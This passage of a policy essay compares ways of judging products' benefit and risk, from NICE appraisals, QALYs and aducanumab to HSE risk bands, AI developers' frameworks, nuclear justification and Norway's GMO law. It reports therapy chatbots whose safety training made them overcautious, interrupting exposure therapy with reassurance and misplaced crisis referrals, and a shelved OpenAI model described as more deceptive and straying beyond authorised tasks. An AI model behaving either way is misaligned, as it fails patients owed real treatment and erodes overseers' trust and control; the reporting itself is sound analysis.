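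LungIMPACT doesn't rule out a different benefit. Of the 558 patients with lung cancer, 53 had X-rays that the software flagged but the radiologist reported as normal, and they waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis. Some of them might have been diagnosed earlier if doctors had followed up the flag. But when specialists reviewed cases where the software and the radiologist disagreed, they mostly found nothing that needed action.

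NICE was more generous to software that finds broken bones. In January 2025, it allowed urgent care departments to use four products for two years while the companies collect more evidence, and restricted a fifth product to research. The available studies suggested staff using the software miss fewer fractures without making more wrong diagnoses. The risk was also low, because a clinician still decides on the treatment and a radiologist checks the X-ray later. At an estimated £1 a scan, the software didn't have to prevent many missed fractures to pay for itself.

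As a condition of the permission, each company must confirm every year that it is gathering the evidence, and NICE can withdraw its guidance if it isn't. NICE also worries that staff could lose the skill of reading X-rays themselves, and suggests they look at the image before seeing the software's answer.

NICE has since recommended more AI products. In draft guidance, its committee recommended five tools that help radiology services detect prostate cancer (Healthcare Today, *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer*, 2026). The same day, 2 December, NICE was also reported to have recommended CaRi-Heart, which looks for inflammation around the heart's arteries on CT scans (AIAIAI.FYI, *NICE recommends CaRi-Heart AI scan test for chest pain patients in England*, 2026, summarising a *Guardian* report).

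### Why separate the two judgements?

The first argument for separation is that the two judgements need different evidence, as LungIMPACT illustrates. A certifier has to know whether the software detects what its maker claims and what happens when it fails. How long patients in Leicester wait for a CT scan matters a great deal to whether the NHS should buy the software, but is irrelevant to the certifier's questions.

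The two judgements partly overlap. When NICE's committee worried about missed cancers, it was considering a risk that the certifiers should already have examined. The committee had good reason to worry, because the studies mostly covered other kinds of patient. An appraiser will often have to revisit questions of safety, so the two bodies will sometimes duplicate work or disagree.

The two judgements also depend on different values. A safety regulator decides how much danger people may be exposed to. An HTA body decides how to share out a limited budget, so it can accept a product that is slightly worse for patients than what they have now. Suppose an AI tool replaced a second human reader, saving the NHS £400,000 but losing ten QALYs. The NHS would save £40,000 for each QALY lost. Since it can usually buy a QALY for less than that, it could gain more than ten QALYs by spending the savings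 elsewhere. NICE judges such products by the same range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. Many people would be uneasy if a safety regulator reasoned this way, and some are uneasy when NICE does.

Whether a tool is worth deploying can also differ from place to place. A tool that reorders the queue for X-ray reports may be worth buying for a hospital with spare CT scanners but worthless to one with a two-month wait for CT scans. Ntais and Talias argue that the EU's new joint clinical assessments can't replace local appraisal because hospitals differ in their staff, equipment, finances and existing care. Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues note that regulators usually work at the national level or above, whereas HTA mostly happens in regions, provinces or states. One safety certificate can reasonably cover a whole continent, but a single judgement of value would be wrong for many of the hospitals there.

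Finally, the two bodies answer to different people. A regulator's decision binds everyone in the country, including patients who would spend their own money on a small chance of benefit, while an HTA body speaks for people who share a budget. It can refuse to pay for a product without forbidding anyone else to buy it, which should appeal to those who want the state to certify only safety. But few patients in England can afford an expensive drug that the NHS won't fund, so for most of them NICE's refusal is close to a ban.

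### Aducanumab

Supporters of a second judgement often cite aducanumab, an earlier Alzheimer's drug from Biogen and Eisai, the companies behind lecanemab. It clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease. Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019 after an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. When Biogen added later data, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial showed no benefit. About a third of patients on the high dose developed brain swelling.

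In November 2020, the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the one positive trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven voted no and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, and three of the advisers resigned. The approval relied on the drug's removal of amyloid, which was a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for the outcomes people care about, in this case memory and independence. The FDA thought that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients and told Biogen to run another trial to check whether it did.

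Biogen priced aducanumab at $56,000 a year. Most people who might take it were on Medicare, which raised its standard monthly premium for 2022 by $21.60 and attributed about half of the increase to the possible cost of this drug. Medicare may pay only for care that is "reasonable and necessary", and in April 2022 it decided to cover aducanumab only for patients in randomised trials. The European Medicines Agency's expert committee had recommended against approving the drug in December 2021 because it wasn't convinced that the drug worked or was safe enough. Few patients took aducanumab, and Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would abandon the drug.

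Medicare's decision saved the public a great deal of money and probably spared many patients a risky treatment of doubtful benefit. But the case is weaker evidence for separation than it appears. As with lecanemab, the European committee answered the same question as the FDA and reached a different answer. Medicare said it had not considered the price. Its main objection, which the FDA's own advisers had also raised, was that nobody had shown that the drug helped patients.

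The only real appraisal of aducanumab's value came from the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, a private American body, which put a fair price at $3,000 to $8,400 a year. Aducanumab is a good argument for having a second institution that can catch the first one's mistakes, but the MHRA's and NICE's compatible verdicts on lecanemab are a better example of two institutions answering different questions.

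### Do QALYs discriminate against disabled people?

Many disability groups object to the QALY, and the invented tool shows why. It gave ten people two extra years each at three quarters of full health. If those people already had a disability, rated in the model at half of full health, the same extra years would count as ten QALYs instead of 15. The cost per QALY would rise from £26,700 to £40,000, and NICE would probably turn down a tool it might otherwise have recommended.

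The ratings are also in dispute. NICE takes them mainly from surveys in which members of the public judge descriptions of ill health. People with disabilities often rate their own lives more highly than outsiders rate them.

American politicians have taken the objection seriously. In 1992 the federal government rejected Oregon's plan to rank treatments for its poorer residents, partly because the ranking relied on such ratings and could break disability law. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 forbids Medicare from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide coverage. A 2024 federal rule goes further, barring health programmes that receive federal money from using measures that discount the value of extending a disabled person's life.

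Defenders of the QALY reply that NICE compares treatments for a whole group with the same condition, rather than choosing between individual patients. Its model normally uses the group's average health. Defenders add that the QALY often favours disabled people because, unlike a measure that counts only years of life, it counts the benefit of a product that relieves pain or restores movement even if the product doesn't lengthen anyone's life.

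That is a good answer for treatments that improve a disability, but it doesn't help someone whose disability is permanent and who needs treatment for something else. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review therefore also publishes a figure that gives every added year of life the same weight, whatever the patient's health. The invented tool would do equally well for both groups by that measure. But a drug that adds two years in good health would score no better than one that adds two years in constant pain. A committee that has both figures can see when the choice of measure changes the result, though it still has to decide what to do in those cases.

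A broader complaint is that no single number can capture what a product is worth. NICE partly agrees, which is one reason it leaves the decision to a committee. In the chest X-ray case, the committee noticed that the software might reject images from people with scoliosis (a curved spine) or severe obesity, because they are hard to X-ray clearly. It asked for research on whether these patients would be disadvantaged, which an average cost per QALY could easily have hidden.

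NICE's manual makes estimates of cost-effectiveness the committee's primary consideration, so any other consideration has to outweigh a figure that looks more precise than it is. For medicines, NICE gives extra weight to QALYs gained by people with severe conditions, but it has not yet applied this to devices and software. But a health service that refused to estimate cost-effectiveness would still have to turn some patients away, and those patients would find it harder to see why or to challenge the decision.

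### Appraising AI outside health

Few proposals would extend HTA to AI outside health care, and none is as well developed as the proposals for an FDA for AI. However, a few governments and charities have tried parts of the method.

In March 2024, the White House budget office told federal agencies to assess any AI system that could affect people's rights or safety before using it. Agencies had to state the expected benefit, support it with measurements where possible, and show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. They were not supposed to use a system unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks. The Trump administration replaced the memo in 2025 but kept the requirement to state the expected benefit. These rules cover some of the same questions as HTA, but largely leave the agency that wants to use the system to answer them. NICE does not let hospitals or their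 suppliers appraise what the hospitals buy.

The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity set up with government money, comes closer. It pays independent researchers to test teaching methods and publishes the cost of each method alongside the evidence for it. In 2024 it reported a trial of ChatGPT with 259 science teachers in 68 schools. Teachers in half of the schools planned lessons using the chatbot and a guide, and teachers in the other half planned without AI. The teachers using ChatGPT spent 31% less time planning, saving about 25 minutes a week, and a panel that didn't know which lessons had been planned with ChatGPT found no difference in quality.

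The trial had a population, an intervention, a comparator and outcomes, and it provides head teachers with information that no safety certificate could. But it didn't measure what the pupils learned, and the foundation has no equivalent of the QALY for comparing 25 minutes of a teacher's time with an improvement in reading.

Schools can at least make a rough comparison. A school district with £400,000 to spend on AI tutoring could compare pupils' test results with those achieved by spending the same sum on human tutors. Hiring software is harder to appraise because the employer pays for it, while much of the benefit or harm falls on applicants. NICE can weigh costs against benefits partly because the NHS both pays for treatment and exists to serve patients. An employer has no such duty to the people it turns down, so an appraiser of hiring software would first have to decide whose benefit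 counts.

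## The case for one judgement that weighs benefit against risk

Supporters of a single judgement think that safety regulators, like value appraisers, have to decide whose benefit counts, because nobody can call a risk acceptable without some idea of what people get in return.

Suppose product A harms two of every 1,000 users and saves 20, while product B harms one and saves nobody. A regulator with a safety limit of 1.5 harms per 1,000 users would admit B and bar A, even though A saves 18 more people per 1,000 than it harms and B does only harm.

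This sum treats harming one person as being as bad as saving one person is good. Suppose instead that it takes *w* people saved to make up for each person harmed. Product A is then worth having if 20 is more than 2*w*, that is, if *w* is below ten. People who think causing a harm is much worse than failing to prevent one might set *w* higher and reject A, but B fails at any value of *w* above zero.

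A defender of certifying safety alone could reply that the limit is too low. If the regulator raised it to 2.5, both products would pass and buyers could ignore B. But the only reason to raise the limit is that A saves 20 people, so the regulator would already be considering benefit.

Adding a separate value appraisal solves only half of the problem. An appraiser modelled on NICE would advise against B, but it could not get A deployed, because the safety regulator would already have rejected it. Drug regulators avoid this problem because they weigh benefit against risk themselves.

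### Proposals to judge AI's benefits and risks together

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large AI companies, says regulators must evaluate safety and efficacy in parallel. It reached this view after convening former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists to discuss what AI regulators could learn from the FDA. In its memo on the discussion, the institute argues that AI will always have potential harms, so regulators have to ask whether the benefits outweigh them, and that clear evidence of specific benefits is missing.

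AI Now wants developers to explain what problem a system addresses, what good it does and where it fails. It does not want regulators to measure that good mainly by profit or growth. In its memo, AI Now warns that an efficacy test could threaten some uses of AI, because nobody has a sound method for checking whether they work.

AI Now also concedes that the FDA's approach suits finished applications better than the models they are built on. A drug company says what its drug treats, and the regulator can test that claim, but the maker of a general-purpose model is much less likely to make a claim specific enough to test.

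In May 2023, Gary Marcus proposed an FDA-like regime to a Senate subcommittee, based on a similar idea. A company would need a safety review before releasing an AI system to 100 million people, and an agency could monitor the system afterwards and recall it. Marcus was more specific about the review than about how to measure the benefit.

The most detailed recent proposal is *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, by Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026). They compared ten instruments for governing AI, including the EU's AI Act, an international management standard and several voluntary labels. None required evidence that a system benefits the people it is meant to serve, so a company could meet the main standards with a product that does no measurable good. They argue that companies treat the minimum standard as the goal because nobody rewards them for going further.

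The proposed remedy is an independent certificate with several tiers, like the ratings for energy-efficient buildings. The lowest tier would rely on the safety tests that responsible companies already run and the records they already keep, and higher tiers would require increasingly strong evidence of benefit.

This would give companies a reason to measure benefit, but their argument calls for a stronger remedy. Product B could still earn the lowest certificate, leaving buyers to notice that it lacked a better one, and Product A could still fail the minimum standard for risk. A regulator making a true single judgement would have to be willing to refuse a fairly safe product that did no good and to accept a riskier one that did a lot of good.

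### How other industries decide what risk to tolerate

British safety regulators have an established method for deciding how much risk is acceptable. The Court of Appeal held in 1949 that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. The case concerned a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. In 1988, after a public inquiry into a planned nuclear power station, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published the levels of risk it would tolerate.

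The HSE's "tolerability of risk" approach has three bands. Risks in the top band are unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances. Risks in the bottom band are broadly acceptable, and the regulator usually asks for nothing more. In the middle band, people may tolerate a risk for the activity's benefits, as long as the operator makes it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), the yearly risk of death that a British nuclear plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

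Suppose a machine gives each of 100 workers a one-in-10,000 chance of dying each year. Over 20 years, the expected number of deaths is 0.2. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, roughly the figure British officials use, a guard that removes the risk is worth £400,000. A guard costing £1 million would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the employer would probably have to fit it, because a cost of two and a half times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate.

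This is narrower than the judgement AI Now and Marcus want. The employer compares the cost of the guard with the risk it removes, and nobody asks whether the factory's products are worth the deaths. The benefits of the activity matter mainly when the regulator decides how much risk people should have to tolerate.

Koessler and colleagues make the same distinction for AI. When they wrote, companies had begun to set limits on what their models could do, but not on how much risk they would accept. A risk threshold would fill that gap by fixing in advance the level of risk above which a company may not deploy a system. In other industries, regulators are often advised to ignore an activity's benefits once its risk exceeds the limit. Koessler and colleagues accept this when a limit is being applied, but argue that whoever sets the limit should always consider the benefits.

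They describe three choices that a regulator must make when setting a threshold. The first is how to weigh possible harms against benefits, since larger benefits can justify a higher threshold. The other two are how much weight to give the cost of safety measures and how cautious to be when these estimates are uncertain.

Other industries have found indirect ways to make the first choice. American nuclear regulators looked at the risks of coal, the main competing way to generate electricity. Shipping regulators borrowed a ratio from aviation, which has good accident statistics and an excellent safety record. They used airlines' revenue as a measure of benefit, calculated the revenue per death, and applied that ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because a scientific discovery can be worth far more to the world than the company earns from it.

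One proposal for certifying AI, in Levy and Perl's *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), is for a public authority to set an acceptable failure rate for a system and the conditions it must work in. Engineers would then run a statistical test to show that the system's true failure rate is below that figure. Levy and Perl present this as a way to separate the value judgement from the engineering, and demonstrate the method on an automatic braking system for cars.

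Separating certification from the judgement about deployment is useful for the same reason that NICE separates assessment from appraisal. But the certifying authority still has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. It can't tell whether a braking system that fails in one of every 10,000 emergencies is acceptable unless it knows how many crashes the system prevents the rest of the time.

### When a safety measure reduces the benefit

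A safety measure can also make a product less useful, and a regulator who looks only at risk may not notice. Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, studied this in therapy chatbots by giving four AI models 250 scenes from prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress. The patient describes a traumatic memory aloud and stays with the distress to learn that it is bearable. A therapist who keeps interrupting to soothe the patient undermines the treatment.

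In one scene, a trembling patient relived facing oncoming traffic in a car crash. A therapist following the treatment manual would just ask how distressed the patient was, to keep them engaged with the memory. The Chinese model Qwen 3.5 instead assured the patient that they were safe in the room and started a breathing exercise. In another, a patient recalled being held hostage, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite advised them to obey the authorities at the scene.

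In the most severe scenes, three of the four chatbots scored between 0.22 and 0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness. Three other AI models scored the replies and flagged 274 cases in which a chatbot brought up crisis lines or emergency services at the wrong moment. Suhas and colleagues blame safety training, which rewards models for reassuring people and directing them to help.

Those scores are shaky because only six scenes were in the most severe group and the AI judges often disagreed about what was appropriate. Their average scores ranged from 0.52 for the strictest judge to 0.90 for the most lenient. All four chatbots also had safety training, so the study can't show how they would have behaved without it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better than the others, scoring 0.72 in the most severe scenes and accounting for only two of the 274 cases, so safety training evidently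 doesn't have to interfere this much.

Still, these examples show that the right reply can depend on the setting. Somebody who tells an ordinary chatbot about a gunman may be in danger, and advice to follow police instructions could save their life. The same advice is a mistake in the middle of exposure therapy. A regulator who checked only for harmful replies could pass a therapy chatbot that was too cautious to treat anyone. A regulator who also considered benefit would have to ask whether patients got better, and might require the same model to behave differently in a clinic.

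### How AI developers weigh benefit against risk

Some AI developers already claim to weigh benefits against risks when deciding what to release. In 2018 Google promised to proceed with AI applications that carried a material risk of harm only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Koessler and colleagues treat this as a very vague kind of risk threshold.

xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, goes further in its risk management framework of August 2025. The framework sets numerical limits on some tests. For example, a model should answer fewer than one in 20 of the dangerous requests it is supposed to refuse. But xAI adds that a model's expected benefits may outweigh the risks that a particular benchmark identifies. Its example is a model that could help hackers but is still worth releasing because it would help defenders more.

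This clause would allow product A, which is the advantage of a single judgement. But it would also let xAI release a model that had failed one of the company's own tests. The clause doesn't specify how large the benefit must be, and a company that badly wants to release a model can usually think of some benefit.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, requires the company to publish a report every three to six months on the catastrophic risks of its models. Each report must include a "risk-benefit determination", in which Anthropic explains whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and why.

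Anthropic's experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. They normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, only after approving the report.

The rule is stricter when the decision depends heavily on marginal risk, the risk a system adds to what other available systems already pose. Anthropic might argue, for instance, that a dangerous model adds little risk because competitors sell similar ones. In such cases, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves, and the company must describe how its competitors compare, what benefits would come from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

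Anthropic's earlier policy was closer to a fixed limit, because it committed the company to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development and the world might be less safe. This is a benefit-risk argument, but the benefit is having Anthropic at the front of the industry.

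That benefit is also the main subject of the section on benefits in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). The section takes up about four pages, compared with more than 70 on the four categories of risk. Anthropic sets aside the good that the AI industry does as a whole and considers only what Anthropic adds. It says that it puts extra effort into valuable uses such as medical research, develops safety methods that other companies can copy, and informs governments and the public about AI.

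This is a sensible baseline. If Claude did not exist, most of its customers would use another company's model, so Anthropic can't fairly take credit for everything they do with it. But this baseline makes the benefit very hard to measure, and Anthropic hardly tries. It reports that non-profits get discounts of 70–75% and that over 10,000 scientists had used its tools for searching scientific literature in the previous 28 days, but neither figure shows whether anyone was better off.

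The determination is two sentences long. Anthropic judged the risks to be low, though it found the effects of speeding up AI development hard to analyse. It concluded that its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test" because the work kept the company in a position to do things that might be beneficial. Anthropic added that the determination might depend more on the section on benefits if the risks rose.

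In its next report, published on 14 August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report also disclosed the serious lapse in safeguards described in that headline. Anthropic still found that its models passed the societal cost-benefit test, according to a summary on the investment site Webull.

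The August report is 186 pages long, and in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for revealing a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. Openness about risk is valuable, but weighing risk against benefit also requires information about benefit. NICE can calculate how much benefit a product must provide to justify its price. By contrast, the February section on benefits gives readers no way to calculate how much risk Anthropic's benefits could justify, so it is not obvious how a change in the risk rating would affect the verdict.

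Other developers are no more precise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many of the policies relied on words such as "severe" without a stated method for measuring severity.

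Even a company with clear limits for each risk would have to combine the risks. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find no settled way to add up risks as different as cyberattacks, discrimination and biological weapons, or to decide whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a whole model. Anyone making a single judgement would have to solve that problem and then weigh the total against benefits that are at least as varied.

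### Two models held back

In 2026 two companies held back powerful models for different reasons. In April, Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in its hacking ability. Instead, it gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

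Mythos Preview is a good case for weighing benefit against risk. The same skill makes it both dangerous and useful, so any safety limit low enough to stop criminals would have kept it from defenders too. Anthropic looked for the group of users with the best balance of benefit and risk. The European Medicines Agency did much the same when it recommended lecanemab only for patients at lower risk of brain swelling.

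The benefit was harder to establish than the danger. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but was unsure how much better the model was in practice at finding them. Finding a flaw also protects nobody until someone fixes it. In November, *Infosecurity Magazine* reported a critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. The review counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

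OpenAI had much less to weigh with GPT-6.1 Astra. Users gain nothing when a model deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI could apply its standard without estimating how much good the model would do. The delay was also short, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Supporters of certifying safety alone can reasonably claim the OpenAI decision as an example. A fixed standard works well when the company can remove a fault without losing much that users value, but badly when the danger and the benefit come from the same ability, as with Mythos Preview.

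### Catastrophes and people who get no benefit

Weighing benefit against risk becomes much less reliable when the possible harm is enormous. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected number of deaths is 8,000, which is the chance multiplied by the number of people. If the model would also save 10,000 lives through better medicine, it passes, because the lives saved exceed the expected deaths by 2,000. But if the true chance is one in 100,000, the expected deaths rise to 80,000 and the model fails, because they exceed the lives saved by 70,000. Nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe well enough to tell those two chances apart.

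Koessler and colleagues think the main objection to relying on risk thresholds for AI is that risk is hard to estimate. There are few past incidents to learn from, and rare disasters are hard to predict in any industry. They therefore recommend that risk thresholds should inform decisions about AI but not determine them. Weighing risk against benefit involves the same uncertainty, which is easier to overlook when the estimate of the benefit is optimistic.

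Mistakes about AI can also be permanent. The FDA can withdraw a drug it misjudged and protect later patients, but a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) can't take back every copy. If a mistake wiped out humanity, nobody could correct it.

Judging each model separately creates another problem. If each of 20 releases has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, a regulator might think each one worth the risk. But the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 2%, and the same regulator might never have accepted that risk if it had decided on all 20 together.

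Judging models by their marginal risk makes this worse, because if five companies have equally dangerous models, each can say that its own adds almost nothing to the danger from the other four. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could all behave recklessly because each expects the others to. Stelling and colleagues found several companies measuring their risks against competitors' and feared that standards would fall across the industry.

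A net figure also doesn't show who benefits and who suffers. If the two people harmed by product A chose to use it, hoping to be among the 20 it saved, they took a reasonable gamble. If they were neighbours who never used it, they had no chance of benefiting, but the net effect is still +18. The philosopher John Rawls objected to this kind of sum because it treats gains to some people as making up for losses to others, as if they were all one person.

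This happens more often with AI than with drugs. AI Now points out that employers, police forces, banks and other powerful organisations often use AI, such as hiring software, on people with less power, who may not know it is being used.

Supporters of a single judgement can answer that a regulator could give extra weight to harm that falls on people who get nothing in return. Governments can also compensate those people, as the United States does for people injured by vaccines, using a tax on each dose. But compensation is no use after a catastrophe, and however much weight the harm is given, a large enough benefit to others can still outweigh it.

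### A fixed ceiling with weighing below it

Many safety regulators deal with these problems by setting a limit on risk that no benefit can justify exceeding, and weighing costs and benefits only for activities below it. In the British version, known as the tolerability of risk, the weighing is mostly about the cost of further safety measures.

A regulator could apply the same idea to whole products. Suppose the ceiling is five harms per 1,000 users, and a third product, C, harms eight people and saves 100.

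| | Harmed per 1,000 | Saved per 1,000 | Net effect | Safety limit of 1.5 | Weighing alone | Ceiling of 5, then weighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 2 | 20 | +18 | Bar | Admit | Admit |
| Product B | 1 | 0 | -1 | Admit | Bar | Bar |
| Product C | 8 | 100 | +92 | Bar | Admit | Bar |

The hybrid gets A and B right, but it bars C, which does the most good of the three, to guarantee that nobody will face more than a certain risk for the sake of others. That is a poor trade-off for something like chemotherapy, where the patients who face the danger also get the benefit and can choose for themselves. It makes more sense for a power station or an AI model whose failures could hurt people who never agreed to the risk.

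The HSE's limits reflect this difference. The regulator tolerates a yearly risk of death of up to one in 1,000 for workers, who are paid and have some choice about the job, but only one in 10,000 for members of the public who live with a hazard for society's benefit.

Regulators can also set lower probability limits for larger disasters. Koessler and colleagues describe a Dutch nuclear rule that limits the yearly chance of an accident killing ten people to one in 100,000, and of one killing 100 people to one in ten million. An accident that kills ten times as many people must therefore be 100 times less likely. Under a rule like this, a company could not justify a small chance of a vast catastrophe by pointing to many ordinary benefits.

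The ceiling is still a value judgement, and regulators disagree widely about it. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the country and the industry. For AI, regulators would also have to show that a model was below the ceiling, which is hard because estimates of its risk are so poor. A strict regulator could refuse any model whose developer can't make a convincing case that it is below the ceiling, but that might keep out a lot of harmless ones.

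Anthropic's policy sets a ceiling of this kind only in certain circumstances. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must delay development and release until it has done so, unless it comes to believe it has lost its lead. A similar promise applies if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. In other cases, Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing but does not commit to doing so.

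A risk limit that no longer applies once a less careful competitor catches up gives the public little protection when they may need it most. Anthropic doesn't believe one company can solve this alone, and thinks it would probably be best for outside bodies to judge the safety arguments of all the leading developers. Koessler and colleagues would also prefer regulators to set the limits, because companies that set them too high don't bear most of the resulting harm.

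## The case for asking whether a system is wanted before asking whether it is safe

A limit on risk usually matters only once a company has built a system and wants to release it. Some critics of AI oversight want to ask earlier whether the system's purpose is good enough to justify exposing anyone to the risk. If it isn't, nobody needs to spend years making the system safe.

Deciding whether a system is wanted still means weighing benefit against risk, as drug regulators do. But a drug regulator's experts judge a finished product, whereas under this fourth position a minister, a parliament or the public judges a proposed use while it is still easy to drop.

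### Justification in radiation protection

Radiation protection has the best-developed version of this idea. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent expert body whose advice most countries follow, has three principles, collected in its *Quotes from Publications on the System of Radiological Protection*. Justification means that any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation should do more good than harm. Optimisation requires operators to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, much like the British ALARP rule. Dose limits restrict the total radiation that any one person may receive from regulated sources. The ICRP intends optimisation and dose limits for activities that have already been justified.

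A product can therefore be unacceptable even when the dose from it is tiny. International safety standards rule out the frivolous use of radioactive material in toys and jewellery, even where a necklace would give its wearer far less than the legal limit. A regulator with only a dose limit would have to allow the necklace. Dose limits don't apply to patients, by contrast, because a tumour may need a very large dose, so the doctor's reason for using radiation matters all the more.

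The ICRP requires only that an activity's benefits exceed its harms, including costs and risks unrelated to radiation. The activity need not be the best option available, and the ICRP says that finding the best one is beyond the responsibility of radiation authorities. A country could therefore justify a nuclear power station even if wind farms would do more good for the same money. An HTA body would insist on comparing the two.

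The order of the principles is also less strict than it appears. The IAEA's *Justification and optimization*, a leaflet from the United Nations' nuclear agency, notes that one of the things to consider when deciding whether an activity is justified is how far an operator can reduce the risk. IRPA, the international association of radiation protection professionals, warns against reopening that decision during optimisation. In practice, somebody has to guess how safe the activity will be, decide on that basis whether it is worth having, and leave others to achieve that level of safety.

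### How Britain decides whether it wants a reactor

Under the *Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004*, the British government must publicly judge a new type of nuclear reactor to be justified before anyone may introduce it. The environment secretary makes that decision, and separate regulators assess safety.

The latest decision concerns a small modular reactor from Rolls-Royce, designed so that factories can make much of it in standard parts. The Nuclear Industry Association applied in July 2024, and the environment secretary, Emma Reynolds, approved the design in March 2026. Both Houses of Parliament must agree before the decision takes effect, according to the UK government's *Nuclear justification approved for Rolls-Royce Small Modular Reactor* (2026).

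Her reasons appear in the UK government's *The Secretary of State's decision as Justifying Authority on the Regulatory Justification*. The benefits are low-carbon electricity, a more secure supply and jobs. She weighed these against the radiation dose to the most exposed members of the public, which must stay below 0.3 millisieverts a year. The average person in Britain already receives 2.6 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources. She also considered waste, accidents and damage to wildlife.

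Much of this depended on work that the safety regulators had not finished. The document acknowledges that nobody can yet say exactly what the electricity will cost or fully quantify the effects of an accident. It relies on the Office for Nuclear Regulation to refuse a licence if the reactor turns out to be less safe than expected. So the minister in effect decided whether Britain would want this reactor if it met the safety rules. It is sensible to settle that question early, but the answer still depends partly on safety.

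The government was hardly a neutral judge either. It had awarded the project a grant of up to £210 million in 2021, and the state-owned company that will develop Britain's first small reactors had chosen the design as its preferred bid. The government also dropped a planned second public consultation, saying the evidence was already so strong. People made similar complaints about earlier reactors, when the energy secretary made the decision. The nuclear policy researcher Paul Dorfman (2010) called for an independent inquiry, which the regulations allow, and warned that people would otherwise distrust the outcome.

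Others think the whole justification step wastes time. Fingleton (2025) led a review for the prime minister, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, that proposed streamlining it. Truman, in *Rolls-Royce SMR receives positive justification decision*, quotes its recommendation that the law treat a reactor as justified once it has planning permission, a site licence or a pass in the second stage of the regulators' design review. The government agreed with the aim and is preparing a single application for all light-water reactors, the most common kind. That is reasonable because the technology is familiar, and Britain has run such a reactor since 1995. But if a safety licence automatically proved that a reactor was wanted, nobody would ask that question separately.

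### Norway's test of social benefit

Norway applies a similar idea to genetically modified organisms. Under its *Gene Technology Act* (1993), the government may approve their release only if there is no risk of harm to health or the environment. It must also give "considerable weight" to whether the release will benefit society and promote sustainable development.

The wording leaves it unclear whether benefit is an extra hurdle or a reason to accept a small risk. The environment ministry has read it broadly. In a 2017 royal decree, *Amendment to the regulations relating to a prohibition*, it took the view that benefit, sustainability and ethics can decide a case when the risk is low but identifiable, and can justify a refusal by themselves.

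The decree banned a modified maize and three kinds of oilseed rape that the EU had authorised for animal feed and industrial use. The oilseed rape was the easier case. Its seeds can survive in soil for years, and Norway's Environment Agency feared they would spill from lorries and spread. The agency had also found no demand for the plants and thought the cost of preventing spills outweighed any benefit.

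The government's advisers disagreed about the maize. The Environment Agency considered it as safe as ordinary maize and found no grounds for a ban under the social criteria. The Biotechnology Advisory Board applied the same criteria, and 15 of its 19 members recommended a ban. They objected that farmers abroad would grow the maize with glufosinate, a weedkiller that Norway bans as too dangerous. They argued that Norway shouldn't benefit from other countries taking a risk it refuses to take at home. The ministry agreed with the majority.

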